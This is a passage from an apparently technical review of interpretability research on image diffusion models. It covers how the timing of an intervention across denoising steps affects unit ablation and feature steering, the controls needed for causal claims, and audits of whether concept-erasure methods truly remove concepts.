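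Li and Chen also looked for critical windows in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 250 pictures of cars generated in 500 steps. They took each picture back towards noise by a varying number of steps, denoised it again, and used CLIP to check which properties had survived. The share of pictures that kept the same background was 25 percent lower after going back 490 steps than after 480. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15 percent between 470 and 490 steps, and the share that kept its colour fell more gradually between 450 and 470. The model apparently fixes the background and size before the colour, and all three within about the first tenth of the process. In portraits of laboratory technicians, generated in 100 steps, the share that kept the same gender fell from over 80 percent to about 50 between 80 and 84 steps back.

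The proofs assume that the data form well-separated groups, each with a fairly simple shape. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removes the assumption about shape and extends the theory to language models, but the theory still concerns the choice between distinct groups. Li and Chen acknowledge that colour, height and orientation vary continuously, so turning an orange car red can take less noise than turning it purple. An object's position is also continuous and may stay adjustable by a few pixels long after its general location is fixed.

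### Moving objects and changing styles

Tinaz and colleagues tested the effect of timing by intervening on sparse features at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They divided denoising into an early stage (the first 40 percent), a middle stage (the next 40 percent) and a final stage (the last 20 percent), and intervened in one stage at a time.

To move an object to a chosen quarter of the picture, they took every feature with the object's name among its labels, added those features' directions to the activations inside the quarter, and subtracted them everywhere else. A segmentation model then located the centre of the object in the finished image. Across ten kinds of object and all four quarters, the object was in the chosen quarter in 80 percent of cases when they intervened in the early denoising steps, 35 percent in the middle steps and 23 percent in the final steps, compared with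 25 percent expected by chance.

In the middle stage of denoising, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left, where there was a teacup. The book stayed where it was, and the teacup turned into a second book. The features could still influence what an object looked like, but the model no longer rearranged the scene to match them.

The intervention's strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. A stronger intervention in the middle stage might therefore have moved more objects, although the images already showed distortions at 400. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early stage needs such a high strength because information bypasses the intervention through the skip connections and the guidance pass without the prompt. The example with two points suggests another possible reason. At high noise, a push of a given size is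 small compared with the spread of the noisy images.

For style, they added one feature at every position of the image. They chose a feature for a cartoon look, one for beach scenes and one for paintings, and tested each on 1,000 prompts. An edit counted as successful if it increased the CLIP similarity between the image and the feature's labels:

| Stage | Successful edits (%) | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance from the original |
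|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 69 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 93 | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 78 | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The success rates overstate the effect of edits in the early and final stages, because any increase counts as a success and random changes would succeed about half the time. The average increase is a better measure, and it was three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. Early edits changed the picture most, but they changed its layout, and the cartoon feature did not reliably produce a cartoon at any strength tried. In the middle stage, the feature produced a cartoon without moving the objects, and in the final stage it altered only fine texture.

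However, each stage had its own dictionary, so the features differed between stages. Since early labels are less consistent, an early "cartoon" feature may have failed partly because it didn't represent cartoons. The experiment shows what the best available features could do at each stage, but not how the effect of one fixed feature changes between stages.

### The same component at different steps

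Two other experiments avoid this problem by changing the same part of the network at different times. In *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) scaled up either the activations entering the second half of a U-Net or those passing through its skip connections. When applied early, both changes mainly altered the image's content. When applied after about 40 percent of the process, scaling the skip connections sharpened edges, while scaling the second half made the image brighter and changed its tone. The evidence is a set of example images, and the intervention covers whole groups of layers.

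Mazur and colleagues ran a more controlled test in FLUX.1[schnell] with four denoising steps. They took the text features that represent "cat", reversed their contribution and made it 30 times as large, either in the first two steps or in the last two. They used 12 prompts with three starting noises each, and people judged the results without knowing which version they saw. Early suppression removed the cat in 72.2 percent of the 36 images, and late suppression removed it in none. In a single watercolour example, suppressing the style's features early removed the style, while suppressing them late had no visible effect. The style result is compatible with the success of style edits in the middle stage of Stable Diffusion, because each of only four steps covers a large part of the process.

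There are two possible explanations for the late failures. By the third step, the cat may have been so firmly established that nothing could remove it. Alternatively, the model may have stopped using the text features because the cat was now visible in the noisy image. Mazur and colleagues' tracing supports the second explanation. For 20 image features, the text stream supplied 89.9 percent of the traced influence at the first step but only 5.4 percent at the last. The shift was about as strong in FLUX.1[dev] but weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the text still supplied about 36 percent at the end. Suppressing the image features for "cat" only in the last two steps would help to decide between the explanations. If the cat disappeared, that would show it could still be removed at that stage, though not through the text features.

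### A concept that passes from block to block

A feature can also lose its effect because features elsewhere in the network take over its role. Lei and Yao could track this in SDXL because their single dictionary covers four blocks and all 50 steps. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, the leading features in a block in the U-Net's first half (down.2.1) were active early and then faded. Features in a block in the second half (up.0.1) became active later and eventually overtook them.

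Activations in general also change in size during denoising, so Lei and Yao compared each block's share of a concept's total activity. The share of down.2.1 generally decreased while the shares of up.0.1 and the bottleneck increased, but down.2.1 kept the largest share for most concepts. The features within each block also changed. In down.2.1, the average overlap between a concept's top five features and those at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485.

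Lei and Yao measured activity and did not test whether the concept's dependence on each block shifts in the same way. Their autoencoder also adjusts every feature by an amount that depends on the step, so part of the change in the leading features could come from the autoencoder instead of the diffusion model. If the concept does shift from down.2.1 to other blocks, ablating a unit of down.2.1 late in the process could have little effect even while the concept is still active in those other blocks. Researchers who examined only down.2.1 might wrongly conclude that the model no longer used the concept.

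### What this means for labelling units

When a unit in a diffusion model is labelled "tree", the label holds only for the range of noise levels at which someone has checked it, a limit that doesn't apply in a GAN. This limit applies to what the unit responds to, and even more to what it causes.

Averaging a unit's effect over all denoising steps can hide it, because effects of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a unit helps to place trees in the early steps and later helps to draw patches of sky between their branches. Ablating it only in the early steps might reduce the area covered by trees by 6 percentage points, while ablating it only in the late steps might increase that area by 6 points. The average effect would be zero, although the unit matters at both stages. Ablating it at every step would be a different experiment, because if the early ablation has already removed the trees, the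 late ablation can't fill the gaps between their branches.

Choosing a step is especially difficult because the features that match an object best can be the least able to move it. In the study by Tinaz and colleagues, features predicted the layout far better from the middle of the process onward, but interventions at those steps mostly failed to move objects. Late in the process, the object is already visible in the network's input, so a feature can match its outline by responding to what is there. Choosing the step with the highest IoU, as the GAN method would suggest, therefore tends to favor features that detect an object over those that determine its position.

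Step numbers are also a poor way to record the range in which a label holds. A step in the four-step version of FLUX.1 covers far more of the denoising process than one of the 500 steps in the test with cars, and two samplers with the same number of steps can space them differently. Noise levels are easier to compare between samplers for the same model, and the theory of critical windows also depends on them.

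## Why do later denoising steps undo an intervention?

An intervention at one denoising step changes the noisy image that enters the next step. The denoiser then processes the whole image again and moves it towards images like those in its training data. Suppose ablating a unit at one step removes half of a tree from the denoiser's prediction of the clean image. The noisy image still contains traces of the tree, and at the next step, with the unit working again, the denoiser may use them to restore the missing half. This tendency of later steps to remove a change is called self-correction. But a change can also persist, or it can lead later steps to produce a different image, such as a lawn without a tree.

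### A worked example with three steps

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the "image" is a single number. Let the data have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the sampler go through the noise levels 3, 2, 1 and 0. A noisy value x then has variance 1 + σ², of which 1 comes from the data, so the best clean prediction is

D(x; σ) = x / (1 + σ²).

This is x/10 at the first step, x/5 at the second and x/2 at the third. With the sampler's update, the three steps become

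x₁ = (2/3) · x₀ + (1/3) · x₀/10 = 0.7 · x₀,

x₂ = (1/2) · x₁ + (1/2) · x₁/5 = 0.6 · x₁,

x₃ = 0 · x₂ + 1 · x₂/2 = 0.5 · x₂.

Now suppose an intervention adds d to the clean prediction at the first step only. The clean prediction has a weight of 1/3 there, so x₁ changes by d/3. The next two steps multiply this change by 0.6 and 0.5, which leaves 0.1d. The same calculation for the other steps gives:

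| Where d is added | Immediate change in the image | Change in the finished image | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.33d | 0.10d | 0.30 |
| Second step | 0.50d | 0.25d | 0.50 |
| Last step | 1.00d | 1.00d | 1.00 |
| All three steps | | 1.35d | |

An early change has a small effect because the early step gives the clean prediction little weight and the later steps then shrink the change. Retention measures only the shrinking, because it divides the final change by the immediate change.

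The last step gives the old image no weight, so an earlier change can affect the result only by changing the denoiser's output. At σ = 1, the denoiser removes half of any difference in x as noise. Intervening at all three steps moves the result by more than d, because the last step adds d in full to what remains of the first two changes.

Real images have many dimensions, and retention differs between them. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solved the case of normally distributed data with infinitely small, deterministic steps. In the notation used here, their result for a small change to the noisy image at noise level σ is

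retention = √(v / (v + σ²)),

where v is the variance of the data along the direction of the change. At σ = 2, retention is 0.98 for v = 100, 0.45 for v = 1 and 0.05 for v = 0.01. A change along a direction in which the training images never vary disappears completely. So a shift in overall brightness may survive where an arbitrary pattern of pixels would not.

Retention never exceeds 1 in this formula. But Wang and Vastola scale the image down as they add noise, and on that scale the same early change can appear to grow. Retention figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers scale the noisy image the same way.

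### When an early push decides the outcome

Data with two separate groups behave differently. Take the example with two data points again, this time with the points at −4 and 4 and the noise levels 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows where two runs end if an intervention adds 2 to the clean prediction at a single step:

| Starting value | No intervention | Added at the first step | Added at the last step |
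|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −2.00 |
| −0.3 | −3.99 | 3.97 | −1.99 |

Later steps completely correct the run that starts at −3. The run that starts at −0.3 crosses the middle, and later steps carry it to the other data point. Its change grows from 0.67 immediately after the push to 7.97 at the end, a retention of about 12. At the last step, the same push moves both runs to about −2, which isn't a data point. No step remains to correct this, so a similar change in a real image could appear as a blend or an artifact.

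An average over many images can hide this difference. If an ablation does nothing to nine images and replaces the tree with a wall in the tenth, the average loss of tree pixels is the same as if every tree had shrunk by a tenth.

Later interventions are also less likely to change the final image. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, added a concept to the prompt partway through generation and kept it there until the end. The later they added it, the less often the concept appeared in the finished image.

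### Why late ablation still fails to remove objects

Suppressing the "cat" features of FLUX.1 in the first two steps removed most cats, but suppressing them in the last two removed none. Self-correction can't explain why the late intervention failed, because hardly any steps remained to reverse it. If a change at the last step survives in full, suppressing the features late should have been the most effective.

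The example so far has treated d as fixed, but in an ablation d is whatever the missing unit would have contributed to the clean prediction. That contribution can shrink once the object is visible in the noisy image, as it did for the text features that Mazur and colleagues traced. Suppose ablating a unit changes the clean prediction by 6 at the first step, 2 at the second and 0.1 at the third. With the weights from the worked example, these ablations change the finished image by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The last change is fully retained but is still the smallest, so a late ablation with no visible effect doesn't show that the unit was unimportant earlier.

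### How much of an early change survives in SDXL

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *ReState*, measured the survival of single-step changes while studying why objects are hard to erase from photographs. They add heavy noise to a photograph, and the model then fills in a masked region where the object was. After every step they restore the original photograph, with the appropriate amount of noise, outside the mask. For each of 163 photographs they also have one of the same scene without the object, which allows them to score a result by

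p = ⟨z − z₀, z₁ − z₀⟩ / ‖z₁ − z₀‖².

Here z is the latent of the result inside the mask, z₁ is that of the photograph with the object, and z₀ is that of the photograph without it. The value of p is 1 when the object is fully there and 0 when the result matches the empty scene. The effect of an intervention is how much it lowers p.

Lee and colleagues compared two interventions, each applied at a single step and starting from the same noisy image. The first prevents the self-attention layers from using information from the object's region. The second moves the clean prediction directly towards an estimate of the background, assembled from similar parts of the photograph outside the mask. They scaled the second intervention to change the clean prediction by exactly as much as the first had. The sampler then continued without further intervention.

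At the first of SDXL Turbo's four steps, the direct correction had an effect of 0.0251, and the attention intervention had an effect of 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A push of the same size in a random direction scored −0.0004, and one at right angles to the background direction scored −0.0006, so neither removed anything. A push towards the true background scored 0.0487.

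The size of a push therefore doesn't determine whether it removes the object. But the result for random directions doesn't show that random changes fade, because the score measures movement along only one line in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a random push is almost perpendicular to it. Such a push would score close to zero even if it survived in full and changed the picture in another way.

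The same two interventions at the first step of other schedules gave these effects:

| Model | Steps | Direct correction | Attention intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 4 | 0.0251 | 0.0020 |
| SDXL Turbo | 8 | 0.0122 | 0.0018 |
| SDXL Turbo | 16 | 0.0059 | 0.0018 |
| Ordinary SDXL | 4 | 0.0088 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary SDXL | 50 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |

Each doubling of the number of steps roughly halved the effect of the direct correction in SDXL Turbo. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the additional steps, which give the model more opportunities to absorb the change. But part of the decline comes from the first step itself. With more steps, the first one covers a smaller drop in noise and gives the clean prediction less weight, so the same correction initially changes the image less.

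To isolate how much of a change survives the later denoising steps, Lee and colleagues moved the model's first prediction of the clean image 10 percent of the way towards the true background. They calculated retention by dividing the change in the finished image by the change in the noisy image entering the second step. The 50 steps of ordinary SDXL removed most of the change, with a median retention of 0.30, while the four steps of SDXL Turbo slightly enlarged it, with a median of 1.38.

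Multiplying these figures by the weight of the first step gives a rough estimate of how much of an early change reaches the finished image. SDXL Turbo's noise level drops from 14.6 to 4.1 in the first step, which gives the clean prediction a weight of 72 percent. In ordinary SDXL, the noise falls by about 11 percent per step over the first few of its 50 steps, so the weight is about 11 percent. A change of size d in the first clean prediction should therefore reach the finished image as about 0.72 · 1.38 · d, or 1.0d, in SDXL Turbo, and about 0.11 · 0.30 · d, or 0.03d, in ordinary SDXL. The estimate multiplies a median by a typical weight and ignores the direction of the change, but it suggests that an early single-step ablation could have an effect some 30 times larger in the distilled model, even if it changed the clean prediction by the same amount.

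SDXL Turbo differs from ordinary SDXL in its weights as well as its number of steps. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that both matter, since the direct correction did much less in ordinary SDXL on four steps than in SDXL Turbo. They treat these mixed settings as diagnostic, because neither model normally runs that way. They don't report retention for ordinary SDXL on four steps, so the difference in retention can't be credited to the number of steps alone. In the worked example, retention from the first of only three steps was as low as in 50-step SDXL, so a short schedule doesn't guarantee high retention.

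The experiment also perturbed clean predictions and attention, not single units, so applying its results to unit ablation is an inference. The inference is reasonable because an ablation can affect later steps only by changing the network's output at the current step, and the sampler then processes all changes in the same way. But how much of a change survives depends on its direction, and Lee and colleagues measured this for pushes towards a plausible background. Zeroing a unit may change the prediction in directions that later steps remove more thoroughly. The experiment also restored the object's surroundings at every step, which may pull the masked region back towards its original content more strongly than ordinary generation does.

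### Survival in other diffusion models

A general formula describes how changes at several steps combine. For small changes, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, write the change in the finished image as

V = Σ Tᵢeᵢ,

where eᵢ is the change that step i introduces and Tᵢ is the product of the derivatives of all later steps. For the first step of the worked example, e is d/3 and T is 0.6 · 0.5. The terms can cancel. Adding d to the clean prediction at the first step and −0.4d at the second changes the result by 0.1d − 0.1d, which is zero, although both steps were altered.

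Guo and colleagues tested how sensitivity varies over time in models trained on ImageNet. They divided 128 stochastic steps into eight windows and pushed the image along smooth or fine wave patterns within one window at a time. In JiT-B, every pattern had the largest effect in the first window. In the diffusion transformer DiT, the peak moved from the third window for a uniform shift to the fifth for a fine pattern, so earlier pushes do not always have larger effects. The comparison depends on how they scaled the pushes. They made each push proportional to the fresh noise that the sampler adds at that step, so pushes are smaller in absolute terms where the sampler adds less noise.

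In DiT, the formula predicted the right windows but overestimated the effects. For the three patterns tested, the largest actual changes were 37, 48 and 88 percent of the predicted ones. Setting a unit to zero can be a large intervention, so derivatives alone may overestimate its effect in the same way.

A second test used errors that arise in practice. To save time, a sampler can reuse one clean prediction for several steps, which introduces a small error at each step. Guo and colleagues compared eight windows of steps for this shortcut in each of four models. Their formula's ranking of the windows correlated with the damage to the finished image at 0.95 to 0.98. The size of the error when it occurred predicted the damage poorly, with correlations between −0.90 and 0.50.

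Diffusion models that plan robot movements vary even more in how much of a change they retain. In *Stochastic Diversity Windows*, Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the random noise of one step and compared how much this changed the next prediction with how much it changed the finished plan. In a 256-step model for navigating mazes, some early changes kept almost their full size or grew. A 25-step model for a robot arm strongly reduced them, and two 100-step models for pushing an object reduced them by several orders of magnitude. The models differ in task, architecture and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it does show that the number of steps doesn't predict how much of a change different models retain.

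### Ways round an intervention

An ablation can fail even when later steps don't correct it. After the tree units in a U-Net's bottleneck are ablated, the second half of the network still receives feature maps through the skip connections, and these may contain enough information to redraw the tree. In that case, the model's prediction of the clean image barely changes, so later steps have little to correct.

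Classifier-free guidance can also undo an intervention, because it exaggerates the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt. Suppose that halfway through generation, the tree has a strength of 3 in the clean prediction with the prompt and 2 in the one without it, because the tree is already visible in the noisy image. With w = 4, its strength in the guided prediction is 5 · 3 − 4 · 2 = 7. An ablation that lowers the strength by 1 in both passes leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the guided strength falls only to 6. The same ablation applied only to the pass with the prompt would lower it to 2.

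Tinaz and colleagues suspected that guidance and skip connections both weakened their early interventions, but they did not test either one separately. If they edited only the pass with the prompt, as their explanation implies, guidance should have strengthened the immediate effect. The skip connections are therefore the more plausible cause. Diffusion transformers would only partly solve the problem, although Tinaz and colleagues expect them to solve it. Even without long skip connections, a transformer adds each layer's output to the features that layer received, so information can bypass an altered layer.

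Other components can also compensate for an ablated one within a single forward pass. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured this in a vision model by ablating blocks singly, in pairs and in groups. Comparisons with random disturbances of the same size showed that the compensation depended on what the block had computed, not just on how strongly the ablation disturbed the network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews similar self-repair in language models.

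Something related may have happened when Jeong and Lee ablated attention heads in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and one concept usually continued to crowd out another. When they ablated the heads only in the early steps, most images again stayed the same. They conclude that the crowding out is spread over many heads. If so, the remaining heads may have been enough to produce it without becoming more active.

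To help tell these cases apart, an experimenter can run one step twice from the same noisy image, with and without the ablation, and compare the two guided predictions of the clean image. If the predictions hardly differ, the information bypassed the unit, other components compensated for its loss, or the unit contributed little at that step. If the predictions differ clearly but the finished images don't, later steps undid the change.

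### What the remedies change

The obvious remedy is to repeat the intervention at every step, so that the denoiser never runs with the unit working and cannot undo the change. Lee and colleagues showed that the number of repetitions can matter. On SDXL's 50-step schedule, they blocked attention to the object for different numbers of steps and compared the filled region with the true background using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures pixel accuracy in decibels (higher is better). PSNR was 11.57 when they blocked attention for eight early steps, 12.47 for eight late steps, 17.17 for the last 38 steps and 17.86 for all 50 steps.

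Even a very strong correction at a single step may not last. On SDXL Turbo, Lee and colleagues replaced more than 99 percent of the first clean prediction inside the mask with the estimated background and left the later predictions uncorrected. In all of these runs they also blocked attention to the object at every step:

| Steps with a direct correction | PSNR |
|---|---|
| None | 15.50 |
| First | 16.85 |
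| Second | 18.18 |
| Third | 18.47 |
| First to third | 18.75 |
| All four | 17.26 |

The first correction was the strongest, but it helped least when used alone because three later steps could revise the region. Correcting the last step as well made the result worse, because the estimated background is an average of several places and therefore too smooth, and no later step remains to restore the missing texture.

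Repeating an intervention at every step can also damage other parts of an image. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) reports that methods which suppress a concept equally at every step intervene unnecessarily where the concept is weak, and visibly degrade the colours, layout and details of harmless images. An experiment that ablates a unit at every step may therefore measure some general damage along with the loss of the concept.

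Ablating a tree unit at a single step tests what it contributes at that noise level, given what the model has already drawn, while ablating it at every step tests what the model generates without the unit. Ablation at every step is closer to the original GAN dissection test, but it doesn't show when the unit matters. It also doesn't eliminate self-correction, because all the other units still process the changed image at every step and may restore the tree from whatever traces remain.

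Models with fewer steps have fewer opportunities to correct an intervention, and a one-step model has none. Its clean prediction is the finished image, so any change to the prediction remains and retention is 1 by definition. This makes one-step models the closest match to a GAN and the easiest to dissect. But distillation changes the network's weights, and a student that must produce the whole image in one step may use a unit differently from a teacher that can revise the image over many. Much may carry over, since the sparse features that Surkov and colleagues learned from one-step images also work in ordinary SDXL, but they did not compare how strongly each model depends on those features. The teacher could do without a unit that the student needs, because its other units have 49 further steps to supply what is missing.

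## What does it take to show that a unit causes a concept?

The claim "this unit causes trees" can rest on several measurements in a diffusion model. A researcher may have ablated the unit at one denoising step or at all of them, and may have looked for trees in the clean image predicted at a given step or in the finished image. These measurements can give different results even when all of them are correct.

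### Four effects of the same ablation

Let z be the starting noise, and keep the prompt and any noise added later the same in every run. X₀(z) is the finished image from the unmodified model, and X_S(z) is the finished image when the researcher ablates the unit during a set S of steps. If s is the share of the image that trees cover, the effect on the finished image is

F(S) = E[s(X₀(z)) − s(X_S(z))],

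where E averages over many starting noises. If S contains a single step, F is the one-step effect. If S is an unbroken run of steps, F is a window effect, and if S contains every step, F is the whole-run effect. Using the same z for both images matters because tree cover usually varies much more between starting noises than an ablation changes it.

The fourth quantity is the immediate effect, which concerns only the clean prediction at step i. Let xᵢ be the noisy image that the unmodified run has reached, D the guided clean prediction and D′ the same prediction with the unit ablated. Then

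P(i) = E[s(D(xᵢ)) − s(D′(xᵢ))].

At the last step, the clean prediction becomes the finished image, so the immediate effect always equals the one-step effect. At earlier steps, later processing comes between the prediction and the finished image. Very early predictions are also too blurred to segment. In that case, a researcher can measure the squared difference between D and D′, which shows that the unit changed something but not that it changed a tree.

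The following made-up results are for four units in a 50-step model whose images are 30 percent trees on average. Each number is the fall in tree cover in percentage points:

| Unit | Prediction at step 10 | Finished image, step 10 only | Finished image, steps 1–15 | Finished image, steps 36–50 | Finished image, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 19 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
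| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units A and B look identical in the first two columns. Removing A for 15 steps prevents most of the trees from forming, but when B is removed, other units compensate. A test at step 10 would miss C, which helps to draw trees only near the end. D seems irrelevant, but another unit may perform the same function.

Lee and colleagues found that blocking attention to an object on SDXL's 50-step schedule had an effect only if it continued over many steps, so a one-step test would have missed the effect. Wu and Summa removed attention sinks from Stable Diffusion 3 during only the first, middle or last fifth of generation. The sinks are strongest early on, yet removing them in the first fifth changed the CLIP similarity between image and prompt by 0.0006, from a baseline of 0.3288. Removing them throughout changed it by −0.0007. How active a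 component is at a given stage is therefore a poor guide to its effect at that stage.

### Removing a unit or restoring it

Ablation tests whether a concept needs a unit. The opposite experiment tests whether the unit is enough to bring the concept back, by taking a run without the concept and copying in the unit's activation from a run with it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats these as two separate estimates of a component's effect. (It calls the restoring version "denoising", which is unrelated to denoising in diffusion.) The two estimates can differ, as with unit D and its partner. Restoring either one could bring back the trees, even though removing either one alone does nothing.

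*Meltdown* (2026) applied the restoring version to a diffusion transformer that generates 3D shapes. At each combination of 32 blocks and 8 denoising steps, it restored 19 activations one at a time, or 4,864 tests per random seed, and repeated the scan with three seeds. Restoring an activation inside a block repaired the shape at only 8 of the 256 combinations. Cross-attention was involved at only one of these 8, and an experimenter who had picked one step in advance could easily have missed it.

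### Would any disturbance have done the same?

Ablating 20 random units is the usual control, and Bau and colleagues used it when they repaired faulty GAN images. But random units may barely activate. If the chosen units' combined activation vector has length 10 and the random units' has length 2, zeroing the random units changes the activations only a fifth as much. A fairer control changes the activations by the same amount as ablating the chosen units.

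The most detailed test of such a control comes from image classifiers, not generators. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* replaces a block's output x with its average x̄, which adds Δ = x̄ − x to the network's features. The control adds the same Δ with its channels shuffled, so the disturbance has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed. The difference between the two drops in accuracy is the content effect, the part of the damage that depends on what the block computed.

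In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points. Shuffled disturbances of the same size, used as a control, lowered it by 1.29 points on average, so the network is sensitive to disturbances at that block regardless of their content. Ablation did significantly more damage than the control at only one of the 12 blocks. In the same test on DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the method can detect when a block's content matters.

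The number of random controls also affects the estimate. For the first block of another classifier, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but 0.32 points when averaged over ten.

Ablating all six attention blocks of the small MambaVision model together caused a 20.6-point drop, while the drops from ablating each one separately added up to 3.0 points. The most damaging size-matched control caused a 7.8-point drop. Blocks that seem unimportant individually can therefore carry a lot of content together, which is also a reason to ablate units in sets.

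For a single unit, shuffling would mean subtracting the unit's map from some other channel instead. The study's second control flips the signs of Δ at random. If ablation sets the unit to zero, flipping the sign of the change doubles the unit. If doubling it removes as many trees as zeroing it, the trees probably disappeared because the change was large.

Diffusion researchers have used controls of equal size for other interventions. Lee and colleagues, for example, pushed clean predictions in random directions. For ablated channels, a more common control is a random set of the same number of channels. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) uses five random sets per noise level to test 140 channels that respond to visual illusions. It uses the same 35 images to select and test the channels, so it also repeats the analysis with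 some images held out. To rule out correction by later steps, it measures the effect of inserted activations after one denoising step as well as after 20.

### How much does zero remove?

Zero seems a natural baseline, but it may be far from the value a unit has when the concept is absent. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* works this out for language models that judge statements true or false. Each statement has a partner with the opposite answer. If a neuron has activation a on the statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then setting the neuron to a value v amounts to a dose of

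λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value.

The same formula could apply to a tree unit. Suppose its activation is 6 with a tree and 2 without, so the midpoint m is 4. Setting the activation to 2 gives λ = −1, while setting it to 0 gives λ = −2, which is twice as far from m as the value without a tree. If the two values were 5 and 3 in another image, setting the activation to 0 would give λ = −4, so the same ablation would be twice as strong there.

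Graded doses also offer an explanation for some apparent self-repair, in which other components seem to step in after an ablation. In four language models, the study first identified one or two core neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. It then varied their dose and measured the contribution of other components:

E(λ) = c + γλ.

Of 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These "counterweights" oppose the core neurons during ordinary operation. With c = 1 and γ = −2, for example, a component contributes −1 normally and +1 when the core neurons are ablated (λ = 0). It appears to start helping after the ablation, although the same linear relation holds throughout. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with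 R² between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models.

This evidence comes from a single task, and the response levels off beyond λ = −1. The evidence concerns compensation within one pass through a network, so it doesn't explain how later denoising steps restore a tree. But it is a good reason to test several doses in diffusion models, where effects can be as abrupt as those Nguyen and colleagues found when they enlarged weights.

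Replacing a unit's activation with its average often disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, provided the average comes from suitable data. In the MambaVision study, tests on larger images showed a content effect of 0.23 points when the averages came from images of that size, and none when they came from smaller images. By analogy, a unit in a diffusion model should have a separate average for each noise level and each guidance pass.

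### Who decides that the tree is gone?

Automatic detectors can be badly wrong about altered images. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to restore erased concepts and scored the results with classifiers. Some images had become nearly uniform orange fields, yet a classifier that had to choose among five labels gave "Van Gogh" a score of 0.84 to 0.93. Bicycle frames filled other images, which counted as successes even though the person in the prompt had disappeared from 99 percent of them.

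People can catch such errors, but they may see what they expect unless they judge the images blind. Mazur and colleagues showed that blind labelling is practical for diffusion models, though they did not measure how much it changed the ratings.

### Has a vanished concept left the model?

If an ablation or weight edit passes all these tests and trees no longer appear, the model may have lost the ability to draw trees, or the prompt may just have stopped leading to them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. A destroyed concept should not return under any conditions, while an avoided one may return when something other than the usual prompt leads to it.

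They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, in percent. For the third column, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompts |
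|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (closed-form edit) | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x (fine-tunes cross-attention) | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u (fine-tunes other layers) | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO (trained against recovery) | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors (subtract a learned weight change) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent (makes the concept less likely) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

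All six look successful with ordinary prompts, but they differ clearly on the other tests. UCE evidently leaves most of the ability to draw the concept in place, as expected of a text-based edit. STEREO resists optimised inputs but does much worse when given a half-made picture, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another.

The methods that resist recovery also damage unrelated concepts most. This makes their low scores harder to interpret. If a model draws only about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably, general damage may be why it fails to recover the erased one. Testing whether the same procedures can bring out a concept that was never erased would help show whether the low scores reflect erasure or general damage.

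In a further test, the models filled in a masked part of a photograph, and the classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the results for every method. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the classifier saw the whole photograph, including the visible part of the object.

Lu and colleagues also examined what replaces the erased concept as the erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on one neighbouring concept, while both versions of ESD produced more varied images. These results fit their two categories, though they accept that some methods fall between the two.

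### An audit from inside the model

Shi and colleagues looked for erased concepts in the activations. Their November 2026 audit covers 67 pairs of an erasure method and a concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original model, found features that responded less to the concept in the erased model, and added back the original model's values for those features during generation. They left the prompts and weights unchanged and tested on scenes they had not used to choose the features.

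The next table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the concept, for one of two ways of choosing the layers. The mean difference and the linear probe are controls that need no autoencoder. The first is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and the second comes from a classifier trained to tell the two apart:

| Added to the erased model | All pairs | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
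|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features weakened by the erasure | 40 | 68 | 24 | 17 | 66 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 20 | 37 | 4 | 18 |
| Linear probe | 5 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
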